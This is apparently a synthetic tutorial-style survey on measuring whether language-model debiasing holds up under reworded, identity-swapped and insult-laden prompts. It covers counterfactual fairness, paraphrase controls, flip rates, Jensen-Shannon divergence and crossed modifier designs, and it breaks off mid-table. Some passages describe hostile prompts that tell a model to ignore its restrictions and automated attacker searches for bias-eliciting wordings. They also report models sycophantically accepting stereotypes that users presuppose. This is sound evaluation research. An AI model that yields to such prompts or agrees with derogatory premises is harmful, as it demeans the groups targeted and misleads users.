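# Robustness of Bias Mitigation to Adversarial Prompt Wording and Toxic Modifiers in Language Models

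## Bias mitigation and the ways wording can undo it

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they reproduce the stereotypes in it. Bias mitigation, or debiasing, means changing a model, its prompt or its decoding (the step that turns the model's probabilities into words) to reduce biased output. Developers test a mitigation on a limited set of prompts, and it may fail when users word the same questions differently, ask about other groups or add an insult.

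*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) studies how the framing of a question changes the bias that a test finds. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was given a story in which Barbara and Richard are the last two people left after a party. The model chose "undetermined", the only answer the story supports, when asked who had acted irrationally, but it chose Richard when asked who had acted calmly and reasonably. A tester who asked only about irrationality would have recorded an unbiased answer.

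One pair of answers could be due to chance, but larger tests also show that bias depends on wording. Across eight open models, Lim and colleagues found about twice as much bias under negative questions as under positive ones on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. The party story shows the opposite pattern, so it is unwise to assume in advance which wording is safer. The debiasing prompts they tried generally lowered the average bias but often left the gap between wordings in place.

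### What counts as bias

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. It divides this bias into representational harms, which demean or misdescribe a group, and allocational harms, which give groups different shares of resources or opportunities. From here on, "bias" is used in this broad sense.

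Stereotyped content is a representational harm that can appear in a single answer. In *BiasFreeBench*, a comparison of mitigation methods, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which of two office mates was productive, the one who jogs after work or the one who uses a wheelchair. The model picked the jogger, although it had no evidence about either person's work.

Some bias is visible only when answers are compared. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had Grok 4 draft an email for a company founder about to negotiate shares with two co-founders. For a male founder, the model proposed that he take 40% and have final authority on key matters, while for a female founder it proposed an equal 33% each and collaboration on key decisions. Neither draft contains a claim about men or women. The researchers sampled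 three answers to each version of a question because two single drafts might differ by chance.

Some cases do not fit neatly into these categories, such as when a model gives one group worse answers. Gallegos and colleagues classify this as representational harm, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats quality of service as a separate dimension. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

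### Where mitigation acts

Developers can try to reduce bias at several stages. They can add copies of training sentences with the group words swapped, so that a profession no longer goes with one gender. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changes the model's weights, for instance by rewarding an unstereotyped continuation over a stereotyped one. Developers can also look for the component that carries gender or race in the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it reads, and remove that component. In the prompt, they can include an instruction to treat groups equally, a warning about a type of bias, or a request that the model check its own first answer. Changes to decoding shift probability away from words that would complete a stereotype as the model writes. Gallegos and colleagues also include rewriting finished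 text, where a separate step finds harmful words and replaces them.

The effect of rewording depends on whether the mitigation is in the prompt or in the model's weights. Other text in the prompt can weaken an anti-bias instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that such instructions brought measured bias close to zero in a bare scenario, but that substantial bias returned once the prompt included a real company's name, location and culture. A change to the weights remains in place whatever the prompt contains, but it may not work for groups or phrasings missing from the training examples.

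A "debiased" model may therefore still be biased. Gallegos and colleagues use the term for the output of any mitigation technique, effective or not, and say explicitly that it does not mean the bias is gone. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed how much bias can remain. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of the BBQ questions that lacked the facts for an answer. Bai and colleagues then gave it a list of sixteen pleasant and unpleasant words and told it to write "white" or "black" after each. In the response they print, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The task never asks for an opinion about race, which may be why training against biased opinions did not prevent this result.

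The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many models designed to be explicitly unbiased still show implicit bias on tasks of this kind. Letting a model reason before it answers reduces this bias, but only in some cases.

### Counterfactual fairness

Comparing answers across groups requires a rule for when they ought to match. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave one for machine-learning predictions: a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

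$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every value $a'$ that the protected attribute, such as race, can take. The person's actual value of the attribute is $a$, and $x$ stands for the other observed facts about the person. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that results when one sets the attribute to $a'$ in a causal model, keeps the unobserved background causes as they were, and lets everything that depends on the attribute change with it. Both sides keep the condition $x, a$, because the comparison concerns one and the same person.

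Kusner and colleagues illustrate the rule with car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, and that members of one racial group like red cars too but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour overcharges that group even though it never considers race. The price is unfair under the rule because changing a person's race while holding their driving temperament fixed would change the likely colour of their car, and therefore their premium.

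Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to text by swapping the words that name groups. Their baseline classifier, a model that scores comments for toxicity, gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They call a classifier $f$ counterfactually fair if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

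for every text $x$ and every swapped copy $x'$ of it, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the tester will tolerate.

Swapping a word changes much less than the operation Kusner and colleagues describe. In the insurance example, it would change the word for the driver's race but leave the car red. A model that relies on such correlated details can pass a swap test and still treat the groups differently. Some pairs also should not get the same score. Garg and colleagues point out that people use "That's so gay" as an insult but not "That's so straight", and a classifier that scored the two alike would miss that difference.

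Two fair answers to an open-ended prompt will rarely be identical word for word, so Demir and colleagues ask that the two versions of a prompt lead to about the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. They label each pair by whether the group changes what a correct answer requires, and they impose this condition only on pairs where it does not.

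### What a robustness claim has to state

A claim that a model's debiasing is robust to rewording can be checked only if it specifies the mitigation, the set of wordings, and whether it concerns the average or the worst case.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that the remaining bias varied with the particular anti-bias instruction, so a result for one instruction does not carry over to another that seems to mean the same thing. A claim about a prompt-based method should therefore specify the exact prompt text and model, not just the type of mitigation.

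*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studies how models decide whom or what to protect rather than social bias, is a good example of how to state the set of wordings tested. It had a language model paraphrase 285 prompts and dropped every paraphrase that either of two other models judged unfaithful. On the 262 that remained, four tested models showed no statistically reliable shift. The paper claims robustness to those rewrites and adds that the result "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect." *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tests its own mitigation on a wider range of wordings, stating the user's identity in more than one sentence form and adding opening lines from real conversations. The mitigation reduced bias under all of them, whereas the results of a debiasing prompt varied far more with the form.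 These tests do not show how either method performs with other forms.

The difference between average and worst case is easiest to see in symbols. Let $b(w)$ be the share of biased answers under wording $w$, and let $W$ be the set of wordings in the test. The two summaries are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} b(w), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{w \in W} b(w).$$

If nine wordings each produce 1% biased answers and a tenth produces 41%, the average is 5%. That might pass a review, but anyone who used the tenth wording would get biased answers 41% of the time. Garg and colleagues define fairness as a worst-case requirement over all pairs, but they measure the mean difference over pairs. For their baseline, that mean was 0.14 on non-toxic comments, while the scores for the "gay" and "straight" sentences differed by 0.96.

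Averages also mislead when bias scores can be positive or negative, because opposite biases cancel out. On yes/no decisions such as whether to approve an insurance claim, Lim and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men by 0.215 (on a log-odds scale) under positive framing and disfavoured them by 0.247 under negative framing. The average of the two is close to zero. For tests with several framings, they propose reporting the largest difference in bias between any two. This detects reversals like Gemma's, but a model that is equally biased under every framing scores zero, so the level of bias has to be reported too.

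*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same thinking to general instructions, reporting worst, best and average performance over eleven wordings of each request. Among the models it tested, larger ones did better on average but were not more robust. Any such worst case covers only the wordings tested, so the worst case over a larger set of prompts that includes them is at least as bad. With only a handful of answers per wording, however, a test can also overstate the worst case, because the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high.

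The choice of wordings matters just as much when the mitigation changes the model's weights. The strongest training penalty that Garg and colleagues tried cut the average gap from 0.140 to 0.002 for the group words used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for other group words. Reporting only the first result would badly overstate how far the mitigation reaches.

### Ordinary variation, hostile users and adaptive attackers

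Most differences in prompt wording are not deliberate. One person asks whether to approve a claim, another asks whether to reject it, and some mention their job or year of birth, all with no interest in the model's stereotypes. For this ordinary variation, the average across wordings is a sensible summary if the test weights wordings roughly by how often people use them.

A hostile user tries to elicit a biased answer with insults, loaded premises or an instruction for the model to ignore its restrictions. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) separates hostile instructions that try to lift a model's restrictions without naming a group from those that also target a particular group. A model that disparages a group named in the instruction may only be complying, but if nobody mentioned the group, the choice of target came from the model.

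An adaptive attacker goes further, reading each answer and adjusting the next prompt to find what the mitigation failed to cover. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) automates this with a tester model that rewrites the prompt based on the previous answer until it gets a biased response or has made five attempts. Staab and colleagues run a longer automated search, which builds new questions from those that draw out more bias, and people check the questions that survive. Every model they then examined, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed bias in some scenarios.

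That finding is compatible with earlier work, cited by Staab and colleagues, that showed little bias in the average conversation. A search can show that bad wordings exist and roughly how hard they are to find. It cannot show how often ordinary users encounter them, especially when the researchers discard every prompt that failed to produce bias, as in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*. To provide evidence against a mitigation, a search must also run on the model with the mitigation in place. Replaying prompts that broke the original model is an easier test to pass, because a developer may have fixed exactly those prompts.

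Adversarial wording is phrasing that someone chooses to make a model produce biased output, and it covers both the hostile and the adaptive case. For an adaptive attacker, the relevant figure is the worst-case result, together with the number of attempts the search allowed.

### The order of work

A tester first builds identity-flipped prompts, which are copies of a prompt with only the social group changed. Because almost any edit changes a model's output a little, the tester also makes control edits, rewordings of similar size that keep both the group and the meaning. The tester then adds toxic modifiers, derogatory words such as "lazy" or "violent" attached to a person or group. Their effect can be measured only by comparison with the same pair of prompts without them.

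The tester measures the recovery rate, which is the share of hidden group names that a model fills in correctly from context, and stereotype reinforcement, which is output that asserts, accepts or elaborates a stereotype. Refusals need a separate count because a model that declines to answer may still have a preference that its output doesn't show. The tester can then use these measures to compare mitigation methods on identical prompts. No finite test set can cover the long-tail prompts, the many wordings that are each rare, so the tester can only estimate the risk they pose.

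## Building identity-flipped prompts and their controls

An identity-flipped pair starts from an ordinary request. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put a one-line note about the user before medical questions, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. One copy describes the user as a Black male and another as a White male, and everything after the note is identical. The model must answer yes or no, so a difference between the answers is easy to see. Finding its cause is harder, and most of the steps below are meant to do that.

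### Choosing the groups and the cue

The choice of groups determines how many comparisons a test must make. Four races and two genders make eight subgroups and 28 possible pairs, and the more pairs a tester compares, the more will differ by chance. Comparing each subgroup with one reference profile cuts the number to seven, but the other subgroups are not compared directly with each other. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave each of their ten invented users a single marker (an age, a gender or a race) because testing every combination would have taken too much computation. This design cannot detect a bias against Black women that neither Black men nor white women face.

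The tester then decides how the prompt will express identity. Every option brings something else with it.

| Cue | Example | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A note that the user is a Black male | Draws attention to the group and may trigger anti-bias training |
| Name | Tyrone | May also suggest age or social class |
| Pronoun or gendered noun | "she", "mother" | Little, but it covers only gender |
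| Self-description | "I go to church" | Can look out of place in an unrelated request |
| Indirect cue | Dialect, or an earlier conversation | Grammar, topic and tone |

A name is useful only if it is strongly tied to the group. Weeber and colleagues took names from North Carolina's voter register and required that 90% of the people with a name belong to the group it was meant to signal. They had no such names for non-binary people, so they used names that men and women share and relabelled the group "unisex", since having a shared name does not make someone non-binary. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives the example of María Quispe, a name that signals both ethnicity and social status. If a model treats her differently, the name alone is not enough to tell whether it responded to her ethnicity or her social status.

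Labels are less ambiguous than names, but according to *Beyond Third-Person Audits* some auditors avoid them because a direct mention of race can trigger a mitigation that masks the underlying behaviour. That is a good reason to test mitigations with labels and indirect cues side by side. Names and labels both miss the identity people convey through how they write, a gap that *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) points out in standard name-swapping experiments.

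The choice of identity cue can determine the result of a bias test. For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved a model's answer from its answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. Two lists of names with little overlap had almost identical effects (a correlation of about 0.99). The effects of African American English, their dialect cue, correlated with those of the other cues for Black users at only about 0.49. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to Black users than to white users with some cues, and less favourable with others. Prompt pairs built on one cue therefore support a conclusion about that cue, but only a tentative one about the group.

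### Swapping the words and repairing the grammar

A program that flips gender by swapping word for word will produce broken sentences, because English "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Demir and colleagues wrote rules that choose between them based on the neighbouring words: "her" becomes "him" after a verb such as "gave" or before a word such as "tomorrow", and "his" elsewhere. The rules do not change quotations, code, web addresses, or phrases like "Black Friday" and "white wine" in which the colour does not describe a person. They apply the rules to a model's answers, but prompts raise the same difficulties. The rules are also reversible, so a tester can check a swap by running it again, which should restore the original text.

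Rules of this kind swap gendered words without identifying whom each word refers to. They turn "His advice to his son was to trust himself" into "Her advice to her daughter was to trust herself." A tester who wanted to change only the parent's gender has also changed the child's, and can't tell which change affected the answer.

Demir and colleagues instead built their prompts with a language model, Kimi K2.5. It identified the person the prompt was about and replaced the word for that person's group, or added a short description if the prompt had no such word. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then checked whether both copies sounded natural and could be answered. A language model handles names and unusual sentences better than fixed rules do, but it may also make other changes. Comparing the two copies word by word will catch most of these.

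### Pairs that stop asking the same question

Even a grammatical pair can be useless if the swap changes the facts. A question about prostate cancer stops making sense when "male" becomes "female", so medical testers usually filter out such cases first. A swap can also change what the law requires. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) describes a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The store may refuse an applicant's baseball cap, but US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so a model that gives the same answer about an applicant's hijab makes a legal mistake.

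A less obvious problem is that flipping an identity can make a prompt implausible. If "my wife is pregnant" becomes "my husband is pregnant", a model may respond with a question about a possible typo. That response could occur because the sentence is rare rather than because of any bias about men.

Prompts that omit relevant facts also make bias harder to identify. Suppose a user asks what salary to request without mentioning experience. If the model suggests less to a woman, it may have guessed that she has worked for fewer years, and people can disagree about whether that guess is bias. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the job, company, location, education and experience in every salary prompt. Because these legitimate reasons for a pay difference were held constant, guesses about them can't explain a remaining gap between the groups.

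Someone still has to decide whether the two answers in each pair should match. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs into three classes. In 1,737, the group should not affect the answer, as with cooking instructions. In 379, it changes what a correct answer contains, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, they accept either a general answer or one adapted to the group. About a third of the pairs were unsuitable for a test that counts every difference as bias.

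### When the answers should differ

If a tester discards all the prompt pairs whose answers should differ, a model that ignores group differences even where they matter will get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness." Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 assumed instead that a fair model treats groups alike.

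Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets, and half the questions in each set call for a distinction between groups. Four sets are descriptive, with answers settled by facts or law, such as which religious groups in a country could more reasonably claim asylum in the United States. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to raise the representation of Black or white Americans in a given occupation. A tester can look up the answer to a descriptive question but has to state the value behind a normative one, and readers who reject that value can reasonably reject the score.

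Two measures summarise the results. On the questions that call for a distinction, let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the number of times it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number of times it sees no difference. On the questions that call for equal treatment, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of times it picks one group or the other. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}.$$

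DiffAware is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group, so a model that always answers "no difference" scores zero. CtxtAware falls when the model draws distinctions where it should not. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly separates the groups on 200 of 1,000 questions that do not. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

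Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Wang and colleagues then added debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models, and DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. In one kind of failure, a model correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation, but answered that neither gender was overrepresented when instructed to be fair. An ordinary flip test could record that change as a success, so a set of prompt pairs needs some whose answers should differ.

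More recent models have the same weakness, though it may not come from a lack of knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment and then answer. Of the five methods compared, this one gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and normative set. Zhang and colleagues argue that models often can recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment when they must decide and answer in one step. That cannot be the whole explanation, because supplying the correct first decision did not always improve the final answer.

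### Why a swap needs a control edit

Even when a pair is sound and its answers should match, the model may give different answers for reasons other than the group. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Rewording one sentence while leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

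On a 70-billion-parameter version, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the rewording changed 6.0%. The difference of 1.4 percentage points was significant (p = 0.038), so rewording accounted for most of the apparent effect but not all of it. A model that changes one diagnosis in seven after a harmless rewording is still a concern for patients, but the remedy is greater stability, which training against gender bias may not provide.

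Yang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of causal inference. A tester wants to change only the patient's gender, but a prompt can express gender in many ways, such as a line in the patient's record, a pronoun, or a noun. Each edit changes both the gender and the wording, and the model may react to either. They therefore call the swap a compound treatment. A clinical trial has the same difficulty when patients respond to being given a pill as well as to the drug inside it. If different wordings of the same change lead to different results, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

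One response is to word the identity swap in several ways and see whether the effect holds. Yang and colleagues instead compare the swap's effect on the output with that of a harmless edit of the same size. They count the tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) that the swap changes, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt so that about the same fraction changes, allowing up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks about pain in her arms when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of 58 tokens, so the control edit also changes one, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

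The size of the control edit affects whether a test detects bias. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a fully rewritten prompt could therefore easily hide a real bias, while comparing a large edit with a tiny control could suggest a bias that doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues saw this second error when they used a fixed extra sentence as the control. Several rewrites in a different style appeared to have significant effects, but most of those effects disappeared when the control was a paraphrase of similar size.

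Paraphrases are imperfect controls because a small change of wording can alter the meaning of a medical case. When that happens, the control changes more answers than it should, and the test becomes too strict. If an identity swap doesn't change more answers than its control, the test has failed to distinguish the effect of the swap from that of rewording, which doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

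### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The figures of 14.9% and 14.1% are flip rates. For $N$ prompts, with $y_i$ the answer to the original and $y_i'$ the answer to the edited copy,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y_i'],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The flip rate is easy to understand, but it ignores every change in the model's confidence that stops short of a different answer.

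Jensen-Shannon divergence captures those changes. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer before and after the edit. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The sums run over the answers $k$. The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two versions have no answer in common.

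For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the original prompt, 0.85 after a gender swap, and 0.93 after a control edit. For the swap, $M$ gives 0.90 to "yes" and 0.10 to "no". The sum comparing the original distribution with $M$ is $0.95\log_2(0.95/0.90) + 0.05\log_2(0.05/0.10)$, or about 0.024, and the sum for the swapped distribution is about 0.018. Their average is 0.021. The table compares this value with those for the control edit and for a gender swap on a second question, where the model was undecided before the swap.

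| Edit | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Answer flips? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap, question 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| Control edit, question 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | No | 0.001 |
| Gender swap, question 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |

The flip rate counts only the last row, where the probabilities barely changed. It doesn't count question 1, where the swap tripled the probability of "no" from 0.05 to 0.15. To test for an effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the divergence under the control edit from the divergence under the swap for each prompt, then check whether the average difference is above zero. On question 1 the difference is about 0.02.

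In simulations with effects of known size, Jensen-Shannon divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The main drawback of the divergence is that it requires the model's probabilities, which the makers of some closed models do not release. A tester can instead estimate them by asking each question many times and counting how often each answer appears. Neither approach works directly on long free-text answers, so the tester has to assign each answer to a category first.

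### What remained after the control

Yang and colleagues reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of altered clinical cases. The original MedPerturb paper had reported that changes of gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues used 100 cases and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three questions about care, four kinds of edit, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models. Five tests showed a significant difference from the matched paraphrases after correction for multiple testing. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", on the smaller model. Neither swapping nor removing the patient's gender had a significant effect on any question.

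With 100 cases, a small gender effect could have gone unnoticed, but the method does find large ones. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, far more than the paraphrases did. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than asking the same question repeatedly did, so controlling only for chance would have counted all 14 as effects of the edit. However, 12 of them changed the answers no more than a paraphrase did.

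A real bias did survive the control in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models had to say whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, which most readers would dismiss. Yang and colleagues also estimated the direction of the change with a regression,

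$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_i$ is $+1$ for a swap to female and $-1$ for a swap to male, $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse"), and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. They found $\beta \approx -0.5$. Making a biography female lowered the odds of "professor" by nearly 40% on average. Few answers flipped because the models were usually very sure of the profession already, but a shift of this size could matter for people whose biographies are less clear-cut.

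The main reservation about another of their results also concerns direction. DiscrimEval is a benchmark of yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. None of its 14 demographic comparisons on the Llama models exceeded the paraphrase control, even though describing a person as Black instead of white moved the larger model by an average of 1.00 log-odds towards "yes". The tests compare the size of the changes and ignore their sign. Paraphrases might push some decisions towards "yes" and others towards "no", while a change of race pushes most of them the same way. The changes can be equally large in both cases, but only the second pattern is discrimination. A tester who suspects a bias in a particular direction should test for that direction.

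### Reversing a model debiased in one direction

Flipped pairs can also show whether a mitigation generalizes beyond its training sentences. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small networks to adjust a language model's weights so that the model assigns equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". It measures the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so the target is 50%. On 253 test items about gender, editing brought Llama 3 8B from 72.25% to 49.18% and Mistral 7B from 70.19% to 46.24%.

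The training covered each sentence in one direction only, so a model could learn to treat "soft" and "determined" equally when the sentence begins with girls and still prefer the stereotype when it begins with boys. To test for this, Xu and colleagues reversed all the gender words in the test items. They also had to swap the labels, because "determined" is the stereotyped word in "Boys tend to be more ___ than girls." Without the swap, a model that prefers the stereotype 70% of the time in both directions would appear to prefer it only 30% of the time in the reversed set.

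They plot the scores on the reversed items without listing them and conclude that the edited models pass. This evidence is weaker than it appears. Their method calculates its edits from batches of test sentences, and they ran the reversal test the same way as the main one, so they may have calculated the edits from the reversed sentences. A stricter test would calculate the edits from the original sentences only, freeze the model, and then test it on the reversed ones.

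When Xu and colleagues replaced words such as "soft" with synonyms, editing Mistral to reduce bias instead raised its gender score from 48.20% to 58.17%. The edit introduced a preference for the stereotype where there had been almost none.

### A checklist for judging a set of pairs

- **Wording:** The two copies differ only in the intended person's group and the grammar that depends on it.
- **Expected answer:** Someone decided for each pair whether the answers should match before seeing what the model said, and stated the value behind any normative judgement.
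- **Facts:** The prompt contains everything that could justify a difference, such as experience in a question about pay.
- **Difference awareness:** Some pairs have answers that should differ, and the report scores them separately.
- **Cues:** The set expresses identity in more than one way, and the report explains how the testers chose any names.
- **Control edits:** Every swap has a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens, and the report gives both results.
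- **Measures:** The report goes beyond the flip rate where probabilities or repeated answers are available, and gives the direction of any shift.
- **Known cases:** A swap that must change the answer does so, and a trivial edit has little effect.
- **Labels:** If the items have stereotype labels, the labels changed along with the groups.
- **Separation:** The developers fixed the mitigation before the test, and no copy of a test prompt was in the training data.

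## Adding toxic modifiers and hostile framing

A toxic modifier such as "lazy" can make an answer more negative without revealing anything about how a model treats a group. If a user asks for a story about a lazy Dutch neighbour, the prompt has supplied the stereotype, and a model that portrays the neighbour as lazy is following instructions. If the user asks why Dutch people are so lazy, the question presupposes that they are, and answering it directly means accepting that claim. A derogatory word also makes a negative continuation more likely for anyone it describes, so a story about a lazy neighbour would be unflattering even if the prompt didn't mention nationality.

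Models often fail to challenge a stereotype that a question presupposes. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) used 200 of the more toxic sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. GPT-4o turned each sentence into a question that assumes the stereotype without stating it, and a simulated user then defended the stereotype for four more turns. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept challenging the stereotype for 2.73 of the five turns, GPT-4o for 1.23 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 0.72. Qwen's average means it must have failed to challenge the stereotype in at least a quarter of the opening questions.

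Harmful agreement, the share of answers that accept the derogatory claim about the group rather than just mention it, is a suitable outcome to measure. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of bias in longer conversations, counts an answer as biased if it makes a stereotype seem true by explaining it through the group's culture or values, but not if it calls the stereotype a misconception. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of loaded political questions, adds a category for answers that neither clearly accept nor clearly reject the premise. Without this category, evasive answers would count as acceptance or rejection.

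### Crossing groups, modifiers and sentence frames

To separate these effects, a tester combines every group with every modifier in every sentence frame. The frames might include a request for a story, a yes/no question and a request for advice. Within one frame, the prompts for one group look like this:

| Modifier | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | my Dutch neighbour | The starting rate for this group |
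| Neutral | my left-handed Dutch neighbour | The effect of adding any adjective |
| Positive | my generous Dutch neighbour | The effect of adding any judgement |
| Toxic | my lazy Dutch neighbour | The effect of the insult, on top of the others |

Four groups, twelve modifiers and ten frames make 480 prompts, before any repeats.

Positively worded questions help to expose response habits that have nothing to do with groups. For this reason, *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a Filipino version of the BBQ benchmark, pairs every negative question with a non-negative one. If a model names the same person when asked who was lazy and when asked who was hard-working, it has a response habit that would look like a stereotype if the test used only negative questions.

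Praise can be a poor control because a flattering claim about a group also generalises about it. *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war, usually counters a stereotype by attributing the outcome to a person's circumstances instead of praising the group. A tester can do the same with whole sentences, for example by writing that the neighbour neglected the lawn because of a broken leg.

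Changing one factor at a time takes fewer prompts, but it can't show whether the effect of an insult depends on the group or the frame. *BiAxisBias* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its main test of 18 conditions. In its separate analysis of a full grid of 24 conditions on seven models, the largest two-way interaction was between the task and the sentiment of the wording, and its size varied about sixfold between models. A test that uses only one frame could therefore easily overstate or understate an insult's effect in other frames.

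A much larger crossed test is SoFa, from Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bias Probing*. It attaches stereotypes to 408 identities, giving 1.49 million statements, and measures the perplexity of each one, which is lower when a model finds the text more likely. A rare identity makes any sentence less likely, so they divide by the perplexity of the identity alone:

$$\text{PPL}^{*}_{i+s} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{i+s}}{\text{PPL}_{i}},$$

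where $i$ is the identity and $s$ the stereotype. The bias score is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across identities, averaged over stereotypes. Religious identities produced the largest differences and nationalities the smallest. The smallest BLOOM model had the worst score of the ten models on SoFa but ranked only sixth on StereoSet, which compares a stereotype with its opposite instead of comparing many identities.

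This division corrects for how rare an identity is, but not for the probability a model assigns to statements about that identity in general. A model might assign a low probability to every sentence about Buddhists' behaviour, whether or not it is derogatory. Running the same calculation on neutral statements would show whether it does.

### The interaction is the quantity of interest

Suppose that harmful agreement for group A is 4% with a neutral modifier and 20% with a toxic one, while for group B it rises from 3% to 9%. The insult adds 16 percentage points for A and 6 for B. Those 6 points show that the insult makes answers worse for B too, so only the other 10 points of A's increase are specific to A. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction:

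$$I = (p_{A,\text{toxic}} - p_{A,\text{neutral}}) - (p_{B,\text{toxic}} - p_{B,\text{neutral}}).$$

Here $p$ is the rate of harmful agreement for a given group and modifier. Simpler comparisons give the wrong figure. For example, the groups differ by 11 points with the insult, but they already differed by 1 point without it.

The next table adds invented results for the same prompts after mitigation.

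| | Neutral modifier | Toxic modifier | Increase | Interaction |
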